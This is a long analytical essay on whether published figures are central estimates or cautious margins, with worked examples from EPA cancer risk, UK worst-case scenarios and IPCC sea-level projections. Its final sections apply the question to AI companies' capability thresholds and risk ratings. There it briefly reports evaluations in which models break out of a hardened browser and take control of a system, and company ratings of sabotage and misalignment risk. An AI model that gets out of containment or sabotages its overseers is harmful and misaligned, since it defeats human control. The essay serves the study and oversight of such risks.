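Suppose a long record shows that a forecaster always reports the 90th percentile of flood heights. She may have lin-lin loss in metres, with low forecasts nine times as bad as high ones that miss by the same amount, or she may have the same loss in the logarithm of the height. If she forecasts 4 metres, her loss in metres is 36 for a flood of 8 metres and 2 for a flood of 2 metres, so the first miss is 18 times as bad. In logarithms, both misses are a factor of two, so the first is nine times as bad. Both loss functions lead to the same forecast every time, so no amount of data could show which one she has.

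Even the functional can be ambiguous. If every predictive distribution is normal, the mean and median are equal, and a forecast below the mean can be read as either a quantile or an expectile. In one of the paper's simulations, the same forecasts are both the 40% quantile and the 35% expectile. The quantile reading implies that high forecasts are 1.5 times as bad as low ones, while the expectile reading implies that they are 1.85 times as bad.

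A skewed distribution can cause a worse mistake. The statistician in Gneiting's simulated market reports the true mean without adjustment, and the outcome falls below it on about 68% of days. An analyst who assumed lin-lin loss would wrongly conclude that she considers low forecasts about twice as bad as high ones. Assuming quad-quad loss would give an asymmetry estimate close to one-half, which correctly implies that she weighs both errors equally, but the analyst would have to know in advance that she reports means.

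Someone who learns that the Fed's late forecast behaves like a 59th percentile can correct for it without knowing whether caution, overreaction or habit produced it, and for many users that is enough. The cause matters if the consequences of forecast errors change, because a deliberate adjustment should change with them but a habit of overreacting may persist. Schmidt and colleagues treat their approach as a complement to estimating loss functions, since an analyst can first establish how the forecasts behave and then look for the cause.

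### Comparing a forecast with the forecaster's own probabilities

The comparison that Engelberg and colleagues made, between forecasters' point predictions and their own probabilities, needs no outcomes.

We can still learn something about a forecaster's loss function if she gives probabilities only for ranges. Suppose she gives inflation a 10% chance of being between 0% and 1%, 50% between 1% and 2%, 30% between 2% and 3%, and 10% between 3% and 4%. Her median must lie between 1% and 2%. Her mean must lie between 1.4% (if all the probability is at the bottom of each range) and 2.4% (if it is all at the top). If her point forecast is 2.8%, it is neither her mean nor her median. It lies between her 60th and 90th percentiles, which under lin-lin loss implies a cost ratio between 1.5 and 9.

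This takes one questionnaire, whereas the record of outcomes gave the same range of uncertainty only after 20 forecasts. The comparison also separates caution from misjudgment better than a record does. A forecaster who is wrong about inflation but makes no adjustment will give two wrong answers that agree. If the answers differ, her point forecast isn't a plain summary of her stated beliefs, though carelessness can also cause the difference.

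The two methods can give conflicting results for the same survey. The record of outcomes suggests that most forecasters reported lower output growth than they expected. But in Engelberg and colleagues' comparison, the minority of point predictions that were inconsistent with the forecaster's own probabilities tended to be too favourable to the economy. The comparison is imperfect, because nominal growth includes inflation, and a favourable forecast has higher real growth but lower inflation. Still, it is a reason to suspect that many of the low forecasts were honest beliefs that turned out wrong.

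### Events without a record

Estimating α, or the functional, requires dozens of forecasts of similar quantities, the outcome of each, and some idea of what the forecaster knew each time. Her loss function must also stay the same or change in a way the analyst can model. None of this is available for a catastrophe that has never happened.

An analyst could estimate a forecaster's lean from her record on ordinary questions and assume that it carries over to other questions. The Fed's forecasts give little support for this assumption, since their percentile shifted even with ordinary changes in the outlook for growth. Someone who reports her median for next quarter's inflation may not do so for the death toll of a pandemic.

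Comparing a forecast with the forecaster's own probabilities could work, because it needs only her answers. It suits quantities such as dates and death tolls. Suppose an expert publicly names 2035 as the date by which a dangerous technology will arrive, but in a questionnaire gives a 10% chance that it arrives by 2035 and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2060. Her public date is her 10th percentile, which under lin-lin loss would be the optimal forecast for someone who considers naming a date too late nine times as bad as naming one too early by the same number of years.

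If a forecaster gives a yes-or-no event a 10% probability, the analyst has no second figure to compare it with. The analyst would need another report of the same belief, made when the forecaster had less reason to shade it, such as an anonymous answer under a proper scoring rule. Even for quantities, comparing the point forecast with the stated probabilities won't reveal caution if the forecaster has shifted the whole distribution, because the two will agree.

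## How public bodies report cautious figures beside central estimates

When a forecaster publishes her central estimate beside her cautious figure, readers don't have to infer how cautious she is from her errors. Some public bodies do this, while others publish only the cautious figure. The table compares the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the UK government, the IPCC, the state of California, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK's official economic forecasts.

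| Body | Subject | Cautious figure | Central estimate beside it | Who chooses the caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Cancer risk from a chemical | Upper bound on risk per unit of dose | Where practicable | The agency, through general guidelines |
| UK government | National emergencies | Worst plausible scenario | None | The department responsible for each risk |
| IPCC | Sea-level rise | High-end curve | Median and likely range | The report's authors |
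| California | Sea-level rise on its coast | 83rd percentile or higher | Median | State agencies, by type of decision |
| OBR | Economy and public finances | None, but it shows alternative outcomes | The main forecast | Nobody adds any |

### Cancer risks

Scientists usually test a chemical by giving animals large doses, then estimate the risk from the much smaller doses people receive. EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) sets out the procedure. An analyst estimates the dose that causes a small increase in cancers, such as 1%, then generally draws a straight line down to zero from the lower 95% confidence limit on that dose. The slope of the line, called the *slope factor*, is an upper bound on the risk per unit of dose.

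Suppose the best estimate is that 2 units a day cause cancer in an extra 1% of animals, and the lower limit on that dose is 1 unit. The slope factor uses the lower limit, so it is 0.01/1, or 0.01 per unit. Using the best estimate instead would give 0.01/2, or 0.005. For someone who takes in 0.001 units a day, the slope factor implies a risk of one in 100,000, and the best estimate implies one in 200,000.

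Both figures depend on the straight line, which EPA uses by default when nobody has established how the chemical causes cancer. There may instead be a threshold dose below which the true risk is zero, a possibility also raised in the dispute over dioxin. A conventional study can estimate extra risk only down to somewhere between 1% and 10%, so it can't show what happens at a risk of one in 100,000. The confidence limit accounts for chance variation in which animals fell ill, but not for the possibility that the line is wrong. So nobody can say which percentile of the predictive distribution the slope factor represents, or what cost ratio it implies.

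Under the guidelines, assessors should present the central estimate with upper and lower bounds "to the extent practicable". EPA's Science Advisory Board recommended in 1997 that the agency do so routinely. The board accepted that cautious bounds suit screening and the setting of exposure limits, while EPA suggests emphasizing the central estimate when ranking chemicals by hazard. Suppose a second chemical has the same best estimate as the first, 2 units, but a poorer study puts its lower limit at 0.2. Its slope factor is 0.05, five times the first chemical's. An agency that ranked the two by slope factor would rate the second as more hazardous only because its study was poorer.

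The term "upper bound" is also too strong. The slope factor describes the average risk in a population, so highly susceptible people may face a higher risk. The factor can also be too low if the study covered only healthy adult workers or left out childhood exposure.

### Worst cases in the UK's risk register

The UK government's National Risk Register describes a *reasonable worst-case scenario* for each of its 95 entries. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Officials give each scenario an impact score and a likelihood band. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page explains that the band is the chance that the worst-case scenario itself will happen at least once. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two for malicious threats. The guide gives no mean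 or median beside the scenario.

Departments choose the scenarios for their own risks, and panels of experts review them. In guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials justify using a worst case for every risk because they might otherwise compare the best case for one with the worst case for another. But worst-case scenarios can still differ in how cautious they are. Under earlier guidance from the inquiry's files, a hazard could enter the assessment if its scenario had a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in five years. The current band for a pandemic is 5–25%, at least 1,000 times as high.

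In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and about 840,000 people die. An internal version in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's files gives the fatality rate as 2.5% of those who fall ill, which produces exactly 840,000 deaths in a population of 67.2 million (0.5 × 67.2 million × 0.025). According to the Cabinet Office's public entry, the scenario makes no allowance for people changing their behaviour or for government measures that slow the disease.

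The likelihood band is harder to interpret. An influenza planning paper released by the inquiry lists four influenza pandemics in about a century (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009) and puts the annual risk at 3–4%. That implies a 14–18% chance of a pandemic of any severity within five years, well inside the 5–25% band. Counting only 1918, by far the deadliest of the four, gives about 5%, at the bottom of the band. The comparison is rough because the register also covers other diseases, but the band seems to fit pandemics in general better than one that kills 840,000 people.

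Users often drop the qualifications. The health department's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (DHSC) keeps the "reasonable worst-case" label but writes that the scenario "projects" 840,000 deaths. *UK warns '25 per cent' chance of 'catastrophic' pandemic* (Walters, 2023), published by the broadcaster GB News, goes further and reports the top of the 5–25% band as the probability, under a headline about a pandemic that "would claim nearly a million lives". The article does mention the worst-case scenario, but the headline omits both the lower end of the band and the words "up to". Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives 210,000 expected deaths from this scenario at 25% and 42,000 at 5%, so someone who read only the headline could overestimate the expected deaths by up to a factor of five.

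In an older internal assessment, charted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza* (2023), officials marked an upper and a lower range around the worst case, whereas the 2026 guide puts each risk in a single cell.

### Sea-level rise

Readers can also remove experts' caution by treating a range as more certain than the experts did. For its 2013 report, the IPCC used the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its models' results for sea-level rise. This range would have had a 90% chance of containing the outcome if the models had captured all the uncertainty. The IPCC doubted that they had, so it called the range "likely", meaning a probability of about two-thirds.

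*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) examined five regional assessments that used these numbers without an IPCC author on the team. Four treated the range as a 90% range, and the fifth used the IPCC's official definition of "likely", at least 66%. None used the meaning the IPCC authors intended, which was explained in a footnote to the summary table. A planner who relied on one of the first four and built to the top of the range would have expected about a one in 20 chance of higher seas, when the IPCC authors meant about one in six.

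The 2013 report also warned that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. Four of the five assessments made some allowance for this, but only one cited the IPCC's warning as its reason.

These misreadings helped persuade the IPCC to change its format in 2021. It had several probability distributions for sea-level rise, each with a different treatment of the ice sheets. The likely range ran from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd among the distributions in which the IPCC had medium confidence. On the same graph, it drew a dashed curve labelled "low-likelihood, high-impact". This curve showed the highest 83rd percentile under very high emissions after the IPCC added two sources it trusted less, a model in which ice cliffs collapse and a survey of expert judgment.

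The curve's caution therefore lies mainly in the choice of distribution. Even under the most pessimistic one, the sea would have a 17% chance of rising above the curve. A reader could easily take "low-likelihood" to mean something much rarer, but the IPCC also applies the term to outcomes whose probability is not well known. Clase describes a study which found that debates among the authors, and the way they settled them, were pivotal in producing the curve.

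California's sea-level rise projections are a good example of reporting cautious figures beside a central estimate. The state's 2017 scientific assessment gave the median, the 17th to 83rd percentile range, the 95th and 99.5th percentiles, and an extreme scenario with no probability attached. In 2018, state agencies reproduced these projections in their guidance for planners and boxed the columns to use. They recommended the 83rd percentile for decisions with low risk aversion and the extreme scenario for decisions with extremely high risk aversion. New Jersey's guidance lets planners choose between a central figure, one with less than a 17% chance of being too low, and one with less than a 5% chance.

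The agencies left the scientists' projections unchanged and marked their own cautious choices with a box. Under lin-lin loss, even California's choice for low risk aversion would imply that building too low is nearly five times as bad as building too high. A planner who disagrees can use one of the other columns. The format can therefore present an estimate and a recommendation together, but this does not show that towns built better defences as a result. Kopp and colleagues, all of whom have worked on IPCC reports, say that the effect of the IPCC's own new format on policy still needs study.

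### A forecast with no caution added

The OBR, by contrast, publishes a central forecast but does not recommend a cautious figure. In its *Forecast evaluation report June 2026* (2026), it says that readers should have only limited confidence in that forecast and shows how the public finances would change under other economic outcomes. The forecast assumes that the government keeps to its stated policy and that no shocks occur, good or bad.

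A forecast of this kind can be "central" without being the mean. Suppose growth will be 2% in a year without shocks, but there is a 10% chance of a crisis that makes it −3%. The central forecast, which assumes no shocks, is 2%, while the mean is 1.5%. A user would have to factor in the crisis herself to get the mean, and would have to start from the alternative outcomes to get a cautious figure.

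### Compounded caution

Many risk estimates are products of several uncertain factors, such as the amount of a chemical that reaches people, the share they absorb, and the harm each absorbed unit does. If an analyst uses the 95th percentile of every factor, the result is well above the 95th percentile of the product, because the factors are rarely all high at once.

Suppose the three factors are independent and lognormal, and their logarithms have the same standard deviation s. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645s above its median on this scale, so the three together are 4.93s above the median of the sum. The variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √3 · s, or 1.73s. The analyst's figure is therefore

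4.93s / 1.73s = 2.85

standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile. For n factors, the distance is √n × 1.645.

The table shows the effect when each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median. The two middle columns are multiples of the product's median.

| Number of factors | All factors at their 95th percentile | True 95th percentile of the product | Percentile of the analyst's figure |
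|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 95th |
| 2 | 9 | 4.7 | 99th |
| 3 | 27 | 6.7 | 99.8th |
| 5 | 243 | 11.7 | 99.99th |

With three factors, the analyst reports four times the figure she intended. Under lin-lin loss, she in effect treats an underestimate as about 450 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, when she meant 19 times. To reach the true 95th percentile, she would have to set each factor at about its 83rd percentile.

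The size of the effect depends on the assumed correlation between the factors. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to about the 98th percentile, and if the factors always rise and fall together, it falls to the 95th.

Critics of EPA's method have long objected that it multiplies cautious choices made at each step and doesn't show how large the resulting overestimate is. EPA's *Summary Response to Public Comments* acknowledges that the combined effect of its default assumptions was "a continuing concern", and that people wanted to know how much each default changed the final estimate. EPA replied that other agencies' procedures commonly raise the same issue. It said its approach makes the best use of relevant data and falls back on protective defaults where data are absent.

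The UK's pandemic scenario also multiplies cautious assumptions together. If a quarter of the population fell ill instead of half, and 1% of them died instead of 2.5%, the toll would be 168,000 instead of 840,000. (These lower rates are invented.) But the UK procedure has a safeguard that EPA's lacks. In the UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025), which uses similar methods to the register, officials first draft the scenario and then judge how likely the whole of it is. If the cautious assumptions compound, officials should then rate the scenario as unlikely, provided they judge all of it and not just the chance of some pandemic.

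An analyst can avoid compounding by giving each factor a full distribution and simulating the product. EPA's guidelines support this where researchers can observe the distributions, as they often can for people's exposure to a chemical. The guidelines also warn that leaving out a major source of uncertainty can give decision-makers false confidence.

### The case for cautious defaults

That warning is a strong argument for simple cautious rules. Suppose the logarithms of the analyst's three factors really have twice the standard deviation she thinks. Her 95th percentile, 6.7 times the median, is then only the 79th percentile, while the crude product, 27 times the median, is the 92nd. Compounding gives her some protection against being wrong about the distributions, which matters most when she knows little about them.

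Fixed rules are also harder to manipulate. According to EPA, curves that fit the same animal data reasonably well can give risks that differ several-fold at the lower end of the observed range, and there is often no biological reason to prefer one. A standard procedure prevents a manufacturer from choosing the curve that gives the lowest risk, or a campaigner from choosing the one that gives the highest. The straight-line default also gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for research, because EPA will consider dropping it only when there is enough evidence of how the chemical acts. If EPA assumed a low risk when evidence was lacking, the manufacturer would gain by not investigating.

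An agency that uses the 95th percentile for every uncertain factor ends up at the 99th percentile for a risk with two such factors and the 99.99th for a risk with five, although nobody decided that the second risk deserved more caution. The rule may suit setting an exposure limit, but it distorts comparisons between risks, and users who don't know about the built-in margin may add their own.

Publishing a central estimate as well would leave the protective rule in place and let other users make their own decisions. When the main doubt is which model is right, EPA's guidelines suggest showing each model's results, with a subjective probability for each where feasible. For the chemical with a best estimate of 2 units, a straight-line model gives a risk of one in 200,000, and a threshold model gives zero. If the analyst thinks the two models are equally likely, she can report a central estimate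 of one in 400,000 beside the cautious one in 100,000, and state the 50% weight so that readers can change it.

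## Are cautious AI risk figures estimates or decisions?

EPA's slope factor is cautious, but readers can trace it back to the animal data. An AI company that announces it is treating a new model as dangerous may give no probability. It may be reporting a belief about the model, or only that it has turned on its safeguards. When people name a year for the arrival of powerful AI, or a probability of catastrophe, readers similarly cannot be sure whether the figure is an estimate or a cautious choice.

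### "Treated as High"

OpenAI ranks its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards for models at the "High" level. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users, as High in biology. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help, but chose to take a precautionary approach. OpenAI gave the same explanation for GPT-5's reasoning model.

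The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. On questions about mistakes in lab protocols, it scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten questions that required a thorough search of the literature. It answered four, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought that it could greatly help people with some laboratory experience, but that its errors could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. OpenAI's main reason for caution was that its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and several minor improvements can together move a model past a threshold.

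Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but thought releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The cost-loss rule shows how both statements can be true. Suppose adding safeguards incurs a loss of 1, and omitting them incurs a loss of 50 if the model is High. Safeguards are then worth adding whenever the chance that the model is High exceeds 1/50, or 2%.

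| Chance that the model is High | Expected loss without safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | No extra safeguards |
| 3% | 1.5 | 1 | Treat as High |
| 30% | 15 | 1 | Treat as High |
| 90% | 45 | 1 | Treat as High |

Given these losses, a company that puts the chance at 3% should make the same announcement as one that puts it at 90%. Readers can therefore conclude from "treated as High" only that the company thinks the chance is above 2%, not that it thinks High is likely.

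The losses of 1 and 50 in the example are invented, and real losses are hard to compare. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, automated monitors send suspicious requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic, which suggests that the precaution causes little loss and so has a low threshold for use. But if the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the threshold in the example doubles to 4%.

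GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a label for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. OpenAI tests whether a model can solve professional hacking challenges, consistently break into web applications, and carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the pass marks "canary thresholds" and says that passing all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Passing therefore makes it more likely that a model is High, but how much more likely depends on how often models below High also pass.

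Suppose the chance was 10% before the tests, and a High model is certain to pass. If 30% of lesser models would also pass, the chance after a pass is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 27%

It is 69% if only 5% of lesser models would pass, and 11% if 90% would. All three figures are far above 2%, so the company can decide on safeguards without knowing which is right.

A fail is more informative than a pass. If High models always pass, a model that fails can't be High, so "does not reach High" is a factual claim, unlike "treated as High". OpenAI made that claim about GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous version, while adding that it expected models to cross the threshold soon, so it doesn't always round up to High. But OpenAI also warns that test results are a lower bound, because better prompting or further training could bring out abilities that the tests missed. How conclusive a fail is therefore depends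 on the effort put into the test.

GPT-5.3-Codex and the older model performed similarly on some of the tests. They did equally well on the hacking challenges, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the web applications, compared with 87% for the older model. That difference is about three of the 102 attempts (three at each of 34 applications), which could easily be luck. OpenAI had found the older model not consistent enough to qualify, so a modest improvement was enough to change the label.

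Some caution also enters the scores. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology, it counts refusals as successes so that they can't hide an ability. On the hacking challenges, it gives the model 12 attempts and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt works. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt then has a 72% chance of solving the challenge. That is a fair measure if attackers can keep trying, but a reader who mistakes the score for the success rate on a single attempt will overrate the model. The tests may also miss some abilities, so it isn't clear whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

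People who repeat the classification may drop the word "treated". Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits" High, although the system card says OpenAI could not be certain that it did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* was more careful with ChatGPT agent, reporting the High classification and then explaining that OpenAI sees a risk and is taking precautions.

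### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

Within a month, OpenAI's statements about Astra, its next flagship model, changed from expressing a decision to giving an estimate. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached this view the night before, after a few days of tests, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

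On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that it did, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released the model two days later and repeated the finding in its *Safety overview* (2026).

Over those 25 days, OpenAI gathered evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

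The finding still involves judgement, because someone has to decide whether success against a few such targets shows that a model can attack "many" of them. Rudner's argument applies to a yes-or-no label like this one, so a company that thinks missing a Critical model is the worse error can reasonably accept less evidence before applying the label.

Astra's safeguards were also more burdensome than those in the example. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it expected the extra checks to slow or stop some legitimate work. But if the burden and the possible loss are both ten times larger than in the example, the threshold is still 2%.

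OpenAI's own later assessment justified its warning about Astra, but a single case can't show whether its warnings are well judged. A company with a 2% threshold should raise many alarms about models that fall short. Suppose its credences across many models were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It would flag 98% of the models, and about half of those flags would be right. If every flag proved right, the company would probably be waiting too long. Past flags are also hard to check, since nobody can observe what novices would have done with ChatGPT agent had OpenAI released it without safeguards.

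### Anthropic's levels and ratings

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model and its use in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy requires the higher standard if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. This puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, which in practice is a low threshold for action.

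Anthropic also had a reason that did not depend on the probability. Adopting the protections early let it test and improve them before it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing with later models in mind, although its previous model did not require ASL-3. Anthropic expected the protections to use moderately more computing power and block some harmless requests, and it reserved the right to remove them. Adopting ASL-3 was therefore a decision, and Anthropic described it as one. Even so, one reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that the company treated as if it had.

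Anthropic also publishes negative findings, which are estimates. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Readers who compare such findings over time need to know whether the threshold has moved, because a model that falls short of a new threshold may have crossed the old one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research.

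Anthropic's overall ratings, such as "low" and "very low", describe the risk that remains after safeguards. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic called the catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 low "given our current mitigations" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's High and Critical ratings describe what a model can do without safeguards, so a single model could be High in capability and low in risk.

Anthropic's risk ratings look more like estimates than precautions, because they have moved with the evidence. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations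 from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Smaller changes can leave the label the same, as in another assessment where Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than" before.

Outside criticism of these ratings has raised the concern that they understate the danger, although cautious figures would usually be suspected of overstating it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this rating. This doesn't show that the rating was wrong, but a company that wants to release a model has an obvious interest in a low rating.

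Ratings in words also leave room for very different numbers. In the August report, Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, meaning roughly that it pursues harmful goals in most situations. Four arguments support this. Two of them suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these words mean 10% and 30%. For someone who starts from even odds and treats the four arguments as independent evidence, the odds are

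(1/9) × (1/9) × (3/7) × (3/7) = 0.0023

which is a probability of about 0.23%. If all four arguments rest on the same evidence, the probability could be as high as 10%. Anthropic also thinks that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from such misalignment. If that means 60%, the remaining risk is between 0.09% and 4%. A user with a threshold of 2% can't tell from the words whether to act.

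In November 2026 Anthropic took a precaution without changing any rating. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay, and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. The delay is clearly a decision, but it may reflect an estimate, since a company would be unlikely to raise its standard if it thought the risk negligible.

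Amodei called the delay very substantial, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A costly precaution would be good evidence that a company believes its own warnings. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors may not have seen the delay as costly, though other news could explain the rise. OpenAI had also postponed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

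### Dates

The *AI 2027* scenario used Daniel Kokotajlo's modal year, and his median was a year later. Neither date is adjusted for caution, whereas a planning date is, because preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives these probabilities for the arrival of a dangerous technology.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of that year |
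|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 12% | 36% |
| 2030 | 9% | 45% |
| 2031 | 7% | 52% |
| 2032 | 6% | 58% |
| Later | 42% | |

Her mode is 2028 and her median is 2031. If planning for a date that proves too late is three times as bad per year as planning for one that proves too early, her best planning date under lin-lin loss is the 25th percentile, 2029. If it is nine times as bad, her best date is the 10th percentile, 2027. She could honestly give any of these four years with the same beliefs.

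People who advise planning for short timelines often argue that lost time is hard to make up, while preparing too early wastes only some effort. This is a reason to start early, but it is not evidence that the technology will arrive early. It also doesn't always favour the quickest plan. Suppose a two-year programme would prevent 10 units of harm if it finished before the technology arrived, and a six-year programme would prevent 30. If both start at the beginning of 2027, the short one has a 76% chance of finishing in time and the long one a 42% chance. Their expected benefits are 7.6 and 12.6 units, so the long one is the better choice. A planner who treated her planning date of 2029 as the actual arrival date would think the long programme useless and give up 5 units of expected benefit.

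Amodei's dates show how easily a possibility can become a prediction. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own successors without human help. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* gives his estimate as "powerful AI" in one or two years and argues that his advice does not match it. He recommends transparency laws first and binding rules later, but SB 53, a relatively modest transparency law, passed almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

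The objection is strongest if one to two years is Amodei's median. If it is the early end of his range, a gradual policy is only slightly easier to defend. Even if he gives arrival within two years only a 20% chance, binding rules now would be worth it under the cost-loss rule if they did less than a fifth of the harm they would prevent in that case. That depends on how harmful a badly designed rule would be, which we can't infer from his date or his median.

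### Personal probabilities of catastrophe

Suppose an expert says there is a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. The table lists five possible explanations for her figure and, for each, a change to the question that would affect her answer.

| Explanation | How she arrives at 20% | What should change her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Her credence is 20% | Only new evidence |
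| Hidden caution | Her credence is lower, and she adds a margin because a low figure would be the worse error | A proper scoring rule, or a separate question about what to do |
| A broader event | She includes outcomes that others leave out, such as a permanent loss of human control | A narrower definition |
| Judgement swayed by severity | Disaster seems likelier to her because it would be so terrible | A milder outcome with the same causes |
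| Advocacy | She wants governments to act | A private answer that cannot influence anyone |

Several of these may be true at once. The influence of severity is the hardest to detect, because someone swayed by it sincerely believes the risk is 20% and will give the same answer in private and under a scoring rule.

A reader can look for a cautious margin by asking her for the beliefs behind the figure. She might say that powerful AI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, that it would then have a 30% chance of developing dangerous goals, and that people would have a 25% chance of failing to stop it. Multiplying these gives 6%, not 20%. The gap could come from a cautious margin, but it could also come from routes to catastrophe that the three questions leave out, such as deliberate misuse. Even if there is no gap, she may have adjusted each of the three answers for caution. For dates and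 death tolls, a reader can compare her public figure with her full distribution.

Her scored forecasts on other questions could show whether she exaggerates in general. Suppose she reports 10% for events to which she gives a 3% chance, and her 3% is accurate. With 29 such questions, an exact test at the 5% level would detect the exaggeration only if none of the events happened, so the chance of detecting it is about 41%. Raising that chance to about 80% would take 76 questions. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but forecasts about AI rarely are, since one unexpected advance can settle many of them at once. Even a good record on questions with nothing at stake would not rule out that she adds a special margin for catastrophe.

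The direction of past forecast errors gives some evidence about whether experts as a group exaggerate AI's abilities to be on the safe side. If they did, progress should usually have been slower than they forecast. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

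The low forecasts of test scores are evidence against a general habit of exaggeration, but weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe. The median expert is not the one who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and someone can underestimate a test score while overestimating the harm that follows from it. The errors may also share a cause. If one new training method raised ten test scores, all ten forecasts would be too low because of it, and together they would be little more informative than one.

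The results of other forecasts are mixed. OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold in cybersecurity soon after GPT-5.2-Codex, and the next version passed all three tests. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that its next models might need stronger protections, and it applied them to Claude Opus 4. In both cases the company itself decided whether its forecast had come true, and it did so by labeling the model as a precaution, without a definite finding. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, by contrast, moved later between the publication of *AI 2027* and January 2026, which suggests that he initially overestimated the speed of progress, though that question has not resolved either.

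There is good reason to suspect that some high figures reflect more than how likely the forecaster thinks a catastrophe is. People who warn of catastrophe usually want something done about it, and they know that a larger number attracts more attention. They may also never have had to separate how likely a catastrophe is from how much it would matter.

But people who think the stakes are that large have less need to exaggerate. Anyone who would want strong precautions at a 1% risk can argue for them using that figure, though an audience may not find it alarming. Employees of AI companies who issue warnings may also be acting against their own interests. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned because he thought the companies were not being nearly careful enough. His resignation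 is evidence of sincere concern but doesn't support any particular probability, and thezvi adds that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction.

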